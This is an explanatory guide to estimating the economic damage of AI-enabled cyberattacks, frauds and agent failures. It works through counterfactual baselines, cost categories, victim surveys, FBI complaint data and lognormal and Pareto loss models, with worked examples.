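# How to estimate the economic damage of AI-enabled incidents, and how to use the estimates

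## What a damage estimate compares

The economic damage of an incident is the difference, in money, between what happened and what would have happened without it, which economists call the counterfactual. An incident is AI-enabled when an AI system helped someone cause it, or failed on its own and did harm. There is no established way to estimate the damage from such incidents yet. In *Mapping the unknown*, a piece for the consultancy Oxford Economics, Alfi and Cone (2026) blame the lack of any consistent system for tracking them. Estimators therefore borrow methods long used for cybercrime and natural disasters.

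The incidents covered here are attacks on computer systems, frauds, and failures of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction). *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) for Congress, describes a widespread attack in February 2026 that an attacker with little skill launched using several commercial AI services. The attacker tried passwords stolen in earlier incidents and got into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Fraudsters can also use AI for phishing, which tricks people into handing over passwords or money, and for deepfakes, which imitate a real person's face or voice. GAO reported in November 2026 that AI makes high-quality phishing content and deepfakes possible. Alfi and Cone wrote in March 2026 that badly managed AI agents had recently knocked major service providers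 offline, at a cost to the companies and their customers.

Courts and legislators need damage estimates for AI-enabled incidents to decide who pays. Surnow's *Who Pays?* (2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes AI developers' liability for what their models do as unsettled. Developers need estimates to set capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which they commit to added safeguards. Regulators need them because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophe partly by a threshold of one billion dollars in damage, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). These users do not all need the same figure. In *The Economics of Natural Disasters* (2010), Hallegatte and Przyluski argue that nobody can define the cost of a disaster without first saying what the figure is for, since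 an insurer cares about insurable damage and a household also cares about its income and health.

### The world without the incident, and the world without the AI

The obvious way to estimate the damage from an attack on a firm is to compare how the firm did with how it would have done without the attack. That baseline has to be forecast, and last year's accounts are a poor substitute. If sales were already falling by 5% a year, a 5% fall in the year of the attack does not show any damage from the attack. Hallegatte and Przyluski describe a harder case, in which a disaster closes a business that was already in trouble. The loss then depends on how long the estimator thinks the business would otherwise have lasted. In their calculations, they assume that the economy returns to the path it was on before the disaster. They consider this the most neutral assumption but concede that it does not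 always hold.

Comparing what happened with a world without the incident gives the damage from the whole incident. To estimate the damage due to AI, the estimator has to imagine the same attackers going after the same targets without it. In the February attack, the attacker already had stolen passwords and the devices lacked a second login check, so a person working by hand could presumably have got into some of them. The damage due to AI is the harm on the devices that this person would not have reached.

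Anterola and colleagues write this as a subtraction. The expected yearly harm from one kind of attack is the number of attempts, N, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, P, times the harm per success, h. The damage due to AI is then

(N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

where 1 marks the world with AI and 0 the world without it, added up over all kinds of attack. Suppose a gang makes 1,000 attempts a year by hand, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim £100,000. That is £1 million a year. With AI the gang makes 1,500 attempts and 2% succeed, at the same cost each, which is £3 million. Against the no-incident world the damage is the full £3 million. AI accounts for £2 million of it. No victim's accounts show which losses belong to which part, so estimating AI's share takes evidence of a different kind.

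Researchers express the same gap in other ways. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) multiplies a baseline, the yearly damage without the AI capability in question, by the percentage that AI adds. It puts the baseline at about $500 billion a year, so a 20% increase would mean $100 billion of extra damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a ratio called uplift, which is the number of attempted attacks with AI divided by the number without it. Each number is calculated as attempts per attacker times the number of attackers. This ratio can mislead on its own. In one of the study's scenarios, espionage by the most capable class of attackers, the estimated number of attacks was lower with AI. Damage could still rise if the remaining attacks succeeded more often or stole more each time.

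A damage estimate also depends on which AI the baseline excludes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a baseline of attackers who make negligible or no use of AI, which suits a question about the technology as a whole. If the question is about one company's model, the realistic alternative may be that attackers use a competitor's, and the damage due to that particular model could then be close to zero. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks specifies a baseline ("without generative AI") but OpenAI's thresholds do not.

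Defenders also use AI, so comparing the actual damage with a world where only attackers lack AI gives a larger figure than comparing it with a world where nobody has AI. An estimate should therefore state who lacks AI in the comparison. Lukosiute and colleagues think the net effect of AI on cybercrime could even turn out to be beneficial. When an AI agent fails, there is no attacker, and the comparison is with the clerk or ordinary software that would have done the job, including the mistakes they would have made.

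### What goes on the list

The costs fall under four headings, which follow Lukosiute and colleagues closely.

| Cost | What it covers | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct loss | Money or assets that leave the victim | Stolen funds, a ransom |
| Response cost | What the victim spends on investigating, repairing and compensating afterwards | Consultants, new equipment, legal fees |
| Defence cost | Spending to prevent incidents, whether or not one occurs | Security staff, spam filters |
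| Indirect loss | Lost output, sales or services, at the victim or at its suppliers and customers | Idle production lines, cancelled hospital appointments |

Direct loss is the easiest part of the damage to see, but it is often a small part of the total. The operator of the Colonial Pipeline paid its attackers $4.4 million in 2021, Surnow notes, and ransomware victims usually also face disruption, legal fees and repairs. The difference between direct loss and total cost can be much larger for crimes that everybody has to guard against. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) reported that the network of hijacked computers that sent a third of all spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than a billion dollars on keeping spam out.

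A firm that spends £1 million a year on security spends it whether or not an attack gets through, so that spending is not part of the damage from any one attack. It belongs in an estimate of what cybercrime as a whole costs, which compares the world with one that has no cybercrime to defend against. About $100 billion of the $500 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate is defence spending, and their total leaves out indirect losses, such as those from idle factories. Dividing that total by the number of attacks would therefore wrongly count defence spending as damage from each attack and omit the indirect losses. Extra defence spending that firms take on because attackers have AI does count as damage due to AI.

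Other researchers define these categories differently. Anderson and colleagues count everything the victim suffers as direct loss, including the time it takes to reset an account, and reserve "indirect loss" for costs that fall on society because a type of crime exists, such as lost trust in online banking. A factory's stoppage is a direct loss under that definition. The UK Home Office's *Understanding the costs of cyber crime* (2018) instead sorts costs by whether they arise in anticipation of crime, as a consequence of it, or in response to it. Classifications can vary even within one study. Lukosiute and colleagues list idle staff time as an indirect loss in their table of definitions but treat it as a response cost when they discuss a UK business survey.

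### Whose loss

The victim's private loss is the loss recorded in its own accounts, which consists of missing money, repair bills, and the profit and fixed wages that lost sales would have covered. The economy's loss is the value added that is lost. Value added is the value of what firms produce minus the inputs they buy, and it sums to GDP across the economy. Welfare loss is broader and includes everything that leaves people worse off, whether or not money changes hands.

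Some incidents cause almost only welfare loss. KPMG's *The economic impact on consumers of cyber attacks* (2025), a study for the UK government, surveyed 1,000 people about losing online banking for three days. The average customer valued access at between £4.34 (what they would pay to keep it) and £15.14 (what they would want as compensation). For a bank with 1.3 million to 15 million customers, one attack would cost those customers between £5.5 million and £231 million in total. Little of this loss would appear in the bank's accounts, and even less in GDP. The figures are uncertain, because when the survey asked people to name the sum they would pay, the estimate was £0, and KPMG left that result out.

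A transfer is a loss to one party that is a gain to another. Sales that move to a rival are the usual example, but fines and settlements are transfers too. After its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax faced $575–700 million in legal settlements, by Surnow's count, and any of that money that reached the people whose data leaked was a transfer. Whether to include transfers depends on the question. *The Green Book 2026* (UK Government, 2026), the Treasury's rules for judging public spending, requires them when assessing the effect on public money and makes them optional when assessing the effect on society as a whole.

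Delayed sales can also inflate an estimate. A customer who waits three weeks for a delivery still pays for it, but a loss figure taken during the stoppage will include that sale unless someone later removes it. Hallegatte and Przyluski list ways firms catch up after a disaster, including working longer hours, rescheduling production and using idle capacity, and warn that these have limits when the losses are large.

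An estimate can double count in several ways. Payments to security firms cover both repair and prevention. Lukosiute and colleagues had already counted repair in their business figures, so they kept only half of the roughly $200 billion that the world spends on cybersecurity each year. They had no data on the split and assumed it. Adding up sales along a supply chain counts the same parts again at every stage. For a destroyed asset, whether to add the lost use depends on whether the asset is replaced. If a house burns down and the owner rebuilds it within a year, the loss is the cost of rebuilding plus the housing lost in the meantime. If nobody ever rebuilds it, adding the lost housing to the value of the house counts the loss twice, because that value already includes all the housing the house would have provided.

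### A factory closed for a week

Suppose a factory sells £10 million of boilers in a normal week. It buys £6 million of parts and energy from domestic firms, so its value added is £4 million. Out of that it pays wages, which it cannot cut at short notice. Attackers break in with the help of AI-written emails, lock the factory's systems and shut it for a week. Customers who would have bought £4 million of boilers wait, and the factory uses spare capacity to make those boilers later at no extra cost. Customers who would have bought another £5 million buy from domestic rivals, which have the same costs and room to expand. Customers who would have bought the remaining £1 million go without. The factory pays consultants £1 million to restore its systems. Among the people who waited or settled for a second choice, 12,000 would each have paid £50 to avoid the trouble.

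| £ million | Factory's private loss | Economy's lost value added | Welfare loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £4m of sales made later | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| £5m of sales won by rivals | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| £1m of sales never made | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Consultants | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Customers' trouble | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The factory lost £6 million of sales for good, because £4 million of the original £10 million came back. It saved 60p of inputs on every pound of those lost sales, so it lost £2.4 million plus the consultants' fee. A newspaper would probably report £10 million of lost sales, which is wrong on any of these views.

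For the economy as a whole, the only lost output was £1 million of boilers. The factory lost £0.4 million of value added and its suppliers lost £0.6 million. Adding the factory's lost sales to its suppliers' would give £1.6 million, because gross output counts the suppliers' £0.6 million twice. The consultants produce as much as ever, but for a different client, so their work does not change GDP. There is still a loss of welfare, because their week's work restored what the factory already had and some other client went without. Hallegatte and Przyluski apply the same reasoning to rebuilding after a disaster, which counts as output but leaves people less to consume.

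The totals reconcile. The factory's loss of £3.4 million, plus losses of £0.6 million each for the suppliers and the customers, minus the rivals' gain of £2 million, equals £2.6 million. A court compensating the factory would use £3.4 million, a finance ministry tracking GDP would use £1 million, and a government deciding how much prevention is worth would use £2.6 million.

Whose losses the estimate counts can matter more than any of this. If the rivals were foreign, the country's lost value added would be £6 million, while the world's would still be £1 million. A ransom of £0.5 million would raise the private loss to £3.9 million but not change value added, and it would raise the welfare loss only if the estimator does not count the criminals' gain. All of these figures compare the closure with a normal week. The damage attributable to AI is only the part that the same gang would not have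 caused without it.

### Typical, average and yearly losses

Losses from cyberattacks have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large losses make up much of the total. If nine firms lose £10,000 each and a tenth loses £10 million, the median loss is £10,000 and the mean is £1,009,000. The median better describes a typical victim's loss, but only the mean gives the correct total when multiplied by the number of victims.

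Official figures can understate total losses by scaling up a typical loss. KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025), also for the UK government, gives an average of £194,729 for a significant attack on a business. This is a geometric mean, which multiplies all n losses together and takes the nth root. KPMG chose it because an ordinary mean overstates what most attacks cost. That is a fair reason to use it for a typical attack, but KPMG also scaled it up to a national total of £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5% of GDP. In the ten-firm example, the geometric mean is about £20,000, and multiplying it by ten gives £200,000, while the true total is £10.09 million. An ordinary mean of KPMG's data would have given a higher national figure, perhaps much higher.

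An estimate of the damage from a past event does not depend on the event's probability, and the only uncertainty is about the costs and the counterfactual. A forecast of yearly losses needs the expected number of events as well as the average cost of each. In its study of consumers, KPMG estimates that an attack on a major hospital causes £11.1 million of harm to patients and expects three such attacks a year, for a yearly total of £33.4 million. It expects a successful attack on online banking about once every four years but gives no yearly figure, because the government department asked it not to for events that may or may not happen in a given year. An insurer would still want the average. An event that costs £100 million once every four years averages £25 million a year, although no single year has a loss of £25 million.

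Published estimates often mix these units. The Home Office review found some studies that gave a cost per incident and others that gave a cost per year or per victim. It lists an average annual cost of £1.2 million for the UK public sector, from the Ponemon Institute, alongside £3 billion a year for the UK government, from the security company Detica. The smaller figure is probably an average per organisation, which would explain much of the 2,500-fold difference. Single events and yearly totals also differ in scale. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a high-end estimate of $10 billion for WannaCry, the worldwide ransomware outbreak of 2017. That is a fiftieth of their estimate of the yearly cost of cybercrime.

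A heavy tail makes the forecast much harder, since a short record may contain none of the largest losses. The UK Government guidance warns that confidence intervals and 90th-percentile figures often miss rare, extreme costs. In the ten-firm example, nine of the ten losses are £10,000, and a 90th-percentile figure would miss the tenth, which makes up 99% of the total.

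## Surveys of victims and crime reports

Most victims of cybercrime never publish what they lost. An estimator who wants a total for a country or the world therefore has to ask people, or rely on the people who complain to the authorities. A victimisation survey does the asking. The estimator draws a random sample of people or firms and asks each one whether it had an incident in the past year and what the incident cost. The total loss is then

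L = N × p × m

where N is the number of people or firms in the whole population, p is the share that had an incident and m is the mean loss among those that did. If 5% of a million firms had an incident and lost £10,000 on average, the total is £500 million. To get from one country to the world, the estimator multiplies again, usually by the ratio of world GDP to the country's GDP.

### From 2,180 British firms to the world

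Lukosiute and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI followed this procedure to estimate what cybercrime costs the world's businesses. They used the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The survey's sample included 2,180 businesses with employees. They preferred it to Dutch and European surveys partly because DSIT publishes its questions and gives mean losses in pounds, while other surveys often give only medians or percentages.

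| Step | Value | Basis | Running result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms with a breach or attack in the past year | 43% | Survey | 43% of firms |
| Of those, firms with a bad outcome | 16% | Survey | 6.9% of firms |
| Mean cost of the worst incident | £8,260 | Survey | £568 per firm |
| Dollars per pound | 1.28 | Exchange rate | $727 per firm |
| All incidents in the year, relative to the worst | 3 | Judgement | $2,180 per firm |
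| UK firms with employees | 1.43 million | Official count | $3.1 billion |
| Adding the public sector | 1.8 | Judgement from GDP | $5.6 billion |
| UK to world | 32 | Judgement from GDP | $180 billion |

Lukosiute and colleagues round the result to $200 billion. The UK part of the calculation, about £4.4 billion, is less than a third of KPMG's estimate of £14.7 billion. DSIT warns against extrapolating its cost data, because the margins of error are likely to be very wide.

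A bad outcome means that money was missing, software was corrupt, staff lost access to files, or something similar. DSIT asked about the cost of only the most disruptive incident, so Lukosiute and colleagues had to guess the factor by which to multiply that cost to include the others. They calculated from the firms' answers about frequency that a firm has about 20 attacks a year on average. If only the worst incident cost anything, the factor would be 1 and the world total about $60 billion. If all 20 cost as much as the worst, the total would be $1.2 trillion. A factor of 20 is far-fetched, since most of the 20 are probably phishing emails that did little or no harm. A factor of 3 would fit a firm whose other 19 incidents each cost a tenth as much as its worst. That seems reasonable, but DSIT gives no yearly total per firm to check it against.

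The factor of 1.8 looks too high. Government spending is about 44% of UK GDP, so Lukosiute and colleagues treat private firms as the other 56% and divide by that. But government spending includes pensions and benefits, which households spend largely in the private sector, so public bodies produce less than 44% of output. If they produced 20%, the factor would be 1.25 and the world total about $125 billion. The factor of 32 assumes that every country loses the same share of its GDP. Lukosiute and colleagues doubt this, citing the Russian security company Kaspersky, which finds ransomware less common in Russia and its neighbours than elsewhere, probably because many of the gangs operate from there.

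Small changes in the survey results also become large changes in the estimate after multiplication. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the share of firms with a breach was again 43%, but 19% of those had a bad outcome, up from 16%. DSIT describes the 19% share as consistent with the old one. With every other input unchanged, it would raise the estimated world total by about $34 billion.

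### The $500 billion baseline

Lukosiute and colleagues use a baseline estimate that combines the business figure with individuals' losses, also about $200 billion, and defence spending of about $100 billion.

For individuals, Lukosiute and colleagues used a survey that Breen, Herley and Redmiles ran in the summer of 2020. About 10,000 American adults answered questions about six kinds of crime, including goods that never arrived, extortion, and bank or card fraud. For each crime, Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied the share of people who lost money by their mean loss, then added the results to get $49 per adult per year. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of that. Only 1.08% of adults lost money to it, with a mean loss of $3,546, so more than three-quarters of the estimate depends on the answers of roughly 110 people.

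The scaling multiplies $49 by 1.25 for inflation, by 267 million US adults, and by 3.8 for the ratio of world GDP to US GDP. It then divides by the share of all cybercrime against individuals that the six kinds cover. The published calculation is inconsistent about this share. The table of inputs lists it as 14%, the formula uses 30%, and the printed result of $240 billion matches neither. Using 30% gives $207 billion, which is close to the figure in the composite. Using 14% gives $444 billion, which would make the composite about $740 billion.

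Even if the share is correct, it is a share of incidents, so dividing by it assumes that crimes outside the survey cost as much on average as those inside it. The crimes outside include investment scams, which are much more expensive, so the figure for individuals is probably too low.

The defence figure is half of the roughly $200 billion that the world spends on security. That total is a midpoint of three market-research estimates for 2024: $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues could not check the methods behind these estimates.

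Together the parts come to about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues do not derive the interval from the uncertainty in each input, so it seems to be a judgement. A factor of 20 in the business calculation would alone push the total above the top of the interval. The baseline omits indirect losses such as stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, and sales that firms lose when people stop trusting online services. It also omits the distress of fraud victims and the suffering of people whom traffickers force to work in scam compounds. Lukosiute and colleagues think these omissions may well exceed the costs they counted. Some espionage is also missing because the victims have not found it yet. Chinese state hackers in the Volt Typhoon campaign kept their access to some American networks for up to five years before anyone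 noticed.

### Scaling up complaints to the FBI

Complaint data are the main alternative to surveys. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints from individuals and businesses, most of them American, and in 2024 they reported losses of $16.6 billion. Only some victims complain, so the estimator divides the reported losses by the share of victims who report and then scales up to the world:

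world loss = (reported losses ÷ reporting rate) × 3.8

A former head of IC3 said that its complaints represented 10–12% of American victims in 2016. Lukosiute and colleagues do not know what he based this on, but it is close to the 14% that the UK's National Crime Agency estimates for fraud. A reporting rate of 10% gives a world loss of $631 billion, and a rate of 90%, which they call extreme, gives $70 billion. They consider this range plausible for direct losses only and have low to moderate confidence in it.

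The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, with losses up 26% from 2024.

| Reporting rate | Multiplier | World loss from 2024 complaints | World loss from 2025 complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.1 | $70 billion | $88 billion |
| 14% | 7.1 | $450 billion | $570 billion |
| 10% | 10 | $630 billion | $790 billion |
| 4% | 25 | $1.6 trillion | $2.0 trillion |

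The 2025 figures are slightly too high because almost $1.6 billion of the losses came from complainants outside the United States, whom the factor of 3.8 then counts again. For estimating damage from AI, it matters more that the 10% row rises by about $160 billion in a single year. Crime may have grown, or more victims may have complained, and complaint data cannot separate the two, so an estimator has no grounds for attributing the whole rise to AI.

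The 14% and 4% rows come from Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026). It uses a 2017 government survey in which about 14% of financial fraud victims reported to law enforcement, and estimates $148 billion for the United States alone. It also mentions studies with rates as low as 4–5%. But victims who tell the local police may not tell the FBI, so the share of victims who report to IC3 is probably below 14%.

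Assuming that unreported losses are as large as reported ones makes the estimated total too high if people with larger losses are more likely to report them. Suppose that ten people lose $100,000 each, a hundred people lose $1,000 each, and five from each group report their losses. The reported losses are $505,000 and the reporting rate is 10 in 110, so the estimate is 11 times $505,000, or about $5.6 million. The true total is $1.1 million.

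There is some evidence that IC3 data have this problem. In 2024, about 256,000 complaints involved an actual loss, averaging $65,000 each. In the Breen survey, the most expensive of the six crimes had a mean loss of about $3,500. This comparison does not give the size of the error, because the survey did not cover investment scams and IC3 also receives complaints from businesses, but it does suggest that multiplying by 10 is too much.

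IC3's figures leave out other costs entirely, and no multiplier can recover them. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025 with total losses of $32 million, or about $9,000 each. These losses do not normally include lost business, wages, equipment or outside help with repairs. Some victims entered no loss amount, and IC3 did not count those who went straight to an FBI field office.

Victims also get some money back after they complain. In 2025 an FBI team tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers worth $1.16 billion and froze $679 million of that. The reported loss could be far above the final loss for one of those victims, but the error in the national total is small, since $679 million is about 3% of all reported losses. Refunds from banks and insurers are harder to track. They mostly shift the loss to the bank or insurer, so an estimator should subtract them from the victim's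 private loss but not from society's.

### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its 2025 data. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total.

| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment scams | $632 million | $8,649 million |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million |
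| Tech and customer support scams | $19 million | $2,135 million |
| Confidence and romance scams | $19 million | $929 million |
| Ransomware | 0 | $32 million |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as a manager or supplier by email to get a payment. The AI-related romance figure includes over $5 million from "distress" calls, in which scammers often clone the voice of a relative who seems to be in trouble.

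The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Part of the gap arises because investment scams, the costliest type, make up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Within investment scams, the gap is much smaller, with an average loss of $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $119,000 overall. Fraudsters who use AI may also differ in other ways from those who do not, so these averages do not show that AI doubles losses.

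The $893 million is an unreliable measure of AI-enabled fraud and could be too high or too low. Victims often cannot tell that a voice or a chat partner was artificial. The FBI points out that AI-related investment losses are a small part of the $8.6 billion total and concludes that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That may well be true, but the share would also be small if most investment scams used no AI. The figure could be too high because the FBI counts complaints that report "AI-related information", which could include a victim who bought into a fake AI trading fund from a fraudster who used no AI. Even when a fraudster did use AI, some of the victims would have lost their money without it.

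The Consumer Federation of America also multiplies the $893 million by 7.1 and gets $6.3 billion. This corrects for victims who did not complain, but not for those who complained without noticing that AI was involved, who may be the larger group.

### How one answer can set the total

Surveys avoid having to guess what share of victims report their losses, but Florêncio and Herley concluded in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that the loss surveys of their day could not be trusted at all. Their argument rests mostly on how survey answers are scaled up. In a survey of 1,000 people from a population of 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

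A few answers can more than triple a survey's estimate of national losses. In 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed 4,917 people about identity theft and estimated the national loss at $15.6 billion, after excluding two answers that it did not believe or did not consider identity theft. Including them would have raised the estimate to $52.9 billion, close to its estimates of $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008. Losses may have fallen by two-thirds and then more than tripled, but it seems at least as likely that the three surveys differed in how they treated a handful of people.

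Errors like these do not cancel out, because a victim who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount. The problem is worse for rare crimes. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent an incident, up to half of the reported incidents could be false. Victims may also be more likely to respond. Florêncio and Herley show that if victims are five times as likely to respond as everyone else, the survey overstates the share of victims about fivefold. They think this happened in a 2007 survey by the research firm Gartner, which found a rate of phishing victims ten times as high as estimates that did not rely on surveys.

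A single large answer could also change the UK business figure substantially. Of the 2,180 firms DSIT surveyed, 43% had a breach and 16% of those had a bad outcome, so the mean of £8,260 is based on about 150 firms. If one more of them had reported a loss of £1 million, and all answers counted equally, the mean would have risen by about £6,700 and the world total by about $145 billion.

Most surveys miss the rare firm with a very large loss, and their estimates are then too low. Suppose that one victim in a thousand loses £10 million and the rest lose £1,000 each, so that the true mean is about £11,000. A sample of 150 victims has an 86% chance of including none of the large losses, in which case its mean will be £1,000. If it includes exactly one, its mean will be about £68,000, so no sample of that size gives an estimate near the true mean. DSIT's survey has this problem with very large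 firms. It counts any firm with 250 or more employees as large, and fewer than 80 such firms provided cost data, while some British employers have more than 100,000 staff.

Even honest and careful respondents can get the amount wrong. DSIT calls its figures perceived costs, and it can only count incidents that firms noticed and were willing to disclose. The wording of the question matters too. In the 2006 identity theft survey, victims' median estimate of what the thief obtained was $500, but their median personal loss was zero. According to Florêncio and Herley, several surveys seem to have based their totals on what the thief obtained.

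### The case for random samples

These are serious objections, but most of them also apply to complaint data. People who complain to the FBI can exaggerate, and a few huge losses can dominate the total. A random sample adds a known chance of selection, so the estimator knows what share of the population the sample represents and does not have to guess whether 4% or 90% of victims came forward. Lukosiute and colleagues prefer surveys for this reason, and cite a 2019 follow-up to the cybercrime study by Anderson and colleagues in support. Who collects the data also matters. Florêncio and Herley quote an earlier paper by Anderson and others, who complained that many statistics come from security vendors and law enforcement agencies with an interest in reporting too much or too little.

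The advantage is much greater for counting victims than for adding up their losses. DSIT's finding that 43% of firms had a breach uses data from all 2,180 firms and barely depends on any one of them. The mean cost depends on about 150 firms, and perhaps on only a few of those. An estimator can therefore trust p a good deal and m much less.

Florêncio and Herley suggest checking m by dividing the mean by the median. For household wealth in the United States the ratio is about 4, which is already too high for an ordinary random sample to be adequate. Gartner's phishing survey fails this check, with a mean loss of $857 and a median of $200, a ratio of about 4.3. They would discard any estimate that gives a mean without a median or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are.

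The UK survey does poorly on that test. In the newest wave, the median firm with a breach put the cost of its worst incident at £0. Three-quarters of these firms put it at £200 or less, and 95% at £4,000 or less. DSIT now concentrates on medians and percentiles, but a median of £0 can't be used to calculate a national total. DSIT also warns that a survey of this size cannot robustly measure rare, very costly incidents.

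One remedy is to sample the top of the distribution separately. For its survey of household finances, the US Federal Reserve sampled 3,824 households with equal probability and added 438 from two very rich groups, with median wealth of $50 million and $300 million. A cybercrime survey could do the same with the largest employers. But a survey that asks about the past year will usually miss an attack that hits one big company in a decade. Estimating those losses requires incident records that go back many years.

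## Loss models built from incident records and insurance claims

Long-running records of cyber incidents come from databases of publicly known cases or from insurers' claims files. Analysts usually estimate yearly losses from these records with a frequency-severity model, which insurers also use for fires and car crashes.

### Simulating a year of incidents

The model estimates how often incidents occur separately from how much each one costs. For the frequency, the simplest choice is the Poisson distribution. If incidents happen independently at an average rate of λ per year, the probability of exactly k incidents in a year is

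e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

To model severity, the estimator fits a curve to past losses that gives the probability that one incident costs more than any given amount. A computer then simulates a year by drawing a number of incidents, drawing a loss for each and adding up the losses. It repeats this for, say, 100,000 years. The average yearly total is the expected yearly loss, which also equals λ times the mean loss per incident. The 1-in-100-year loss is the total that 1% of the simulated years exceed, so it has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year.

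The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2022), by the research firm Cyentia Institute, applies this method to about 77,000 publicly known incidents from 2012 to 2021. The incident records came from Advisen, a company that collects data on cyber losses. In the study's simulation, a firm has an 87% chance of having no publicly known incident in a given year, a 4.8% chance of losing $1 million or more, and a 1.8% chance of losing $10 million or more.

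### Lognormal and Pareto losses

The results depend heavily on the severity curve. Losses are lognormal if their logarithms follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. With median m and spread σ (the standard deviation of the logarithms),

P(loss > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − ln m) ÷ σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean is always larger than the median. To see by how much, write a loss as m × e^(σZ), where Z is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of e^(σZ) is

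∫ e^(σz) × (1/√(2π)) × e^(−z²/2) dz

The exponents combine to σz − z²/2, which equals σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2. The integral is therefore e^(σ²/2) times the area under a bell curve centred on σ, and that area is 1. So

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

The mean is about 7 times the median at σ = 2 and 23 times at σ = 2.5. Suppose a firm has one incident every ten years on average, with a median loss of £100,000.

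| σ | Mean ÷ median | Expected yearly loss | Exceeded once in 20 years | Once in 100 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7.4 | £74,000 | £0.1m | £1.3m | £10m |
| 2.5 | 23 | £228,000 | £0.1m | £2.5m | £34m |
| 3.2 | 167 | £1.7m | £0.1m | £6m | £170m |

A typical incident costs the same in all three rows, but the expected yearly loss in the last row is 23 times that in the first.

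Real data cover roughly this range. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) gives a median loss of $603,000 and a mean of $14 million for the last ten years of its 2008 to 2024 data, a ratio of 23, which matches σ = 2.5. *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) cites four earlier collections of cyber losses with means between 14 and 31 times their medians. The 2022 Cyentia data are more spread out. A quarter of the losses were below $29,000 and a quarter above $2 million, which implies a σ of about 3.1.

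The main alternative for large losses is the Pareto distribution. Above some minimum x₀,

P(loss > x) = (x₀ ÷ x)^α

With α = 1, doubling the size of a loss halves the probability of exceeding it, however large the loss is. The mean is αx₀ ÷ (α − 1) if α is greater than 1. Otherwise it is infinite, so the average of the recorded losses tends to keep rising as more losses come in.

A lognormal and a Pareto distribution can fit the same records equally well but give different probabilities for losses larger than any on record. Suppose both put 1% of losses above £34 million. The chance that a loss exceeds £3.4 billion is then about 1 in 65,000 under a lognormal with a median of £100,000 and σ = 2.5, but 1 in 10,000 under a Pareto with α = 1. Cyentia's lognormal fits its 2022 data well up to about $1 billion but predicts fewer losses above that than occurred. One study that Woods and colleagues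 cite uses a lognormal for most losses and a Pareto-type curve for the largest, which seems a sensible compromise.

### How KPMG reached £14.7 billion

KPMG's national estimate for the UK government is simpler than these models. It multiplies a number of attacks by an average cost, without simulation. KPMG took the costs from Cyentia's 2022 study because it thought that DSIT's survey would miss the most damaging attacks and that firms' own cost figures were unreliable. About 74% of the organisations in Cyentia's sample are American, so KPMG had to assume that an attack costs a British firm as much as an American one.

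It took the number of attacks from DSIT's 2024 survey, counting firms that had a bad outcome and a cost above £500. Multiplying its figures gives the last column.

| Employees | UK firms | Share attacked | Firms attacked | Average cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–9 | 2,428,740 | 2.9% | 70,242 | £152,766 | £10.7bn |
| 10–49 | 241,165 | 4.3% | 10,357 | £236,832 | £2.5bn |
| 50–249 | 43,580 | 6.6% | 2,880 | £216,818 | £0.6bn |
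| 250 or more | 11,285 | 10.9% | 1,229 | £712,349 | £0.9bn |
| All | 2,724,770 | 3.1% | 84,708 | £173,000 | £14.7bn |

The overall average here is £173,000. KPMG's headline figure of £194,729 is an average over the mix of firms attacked in the United States, where fewer victims are very small.

The average costs all come from Cyentia's geometric means, which makes the national total too low. For lognormal losses, the geometric mean equals the median, and the ordinary mean is larger by a factor of e^(σ²/2). In Cyentia's 2022 data, the geometric mean is $266,000 and the ordinary mean is over $25 million, about 95 times as much.

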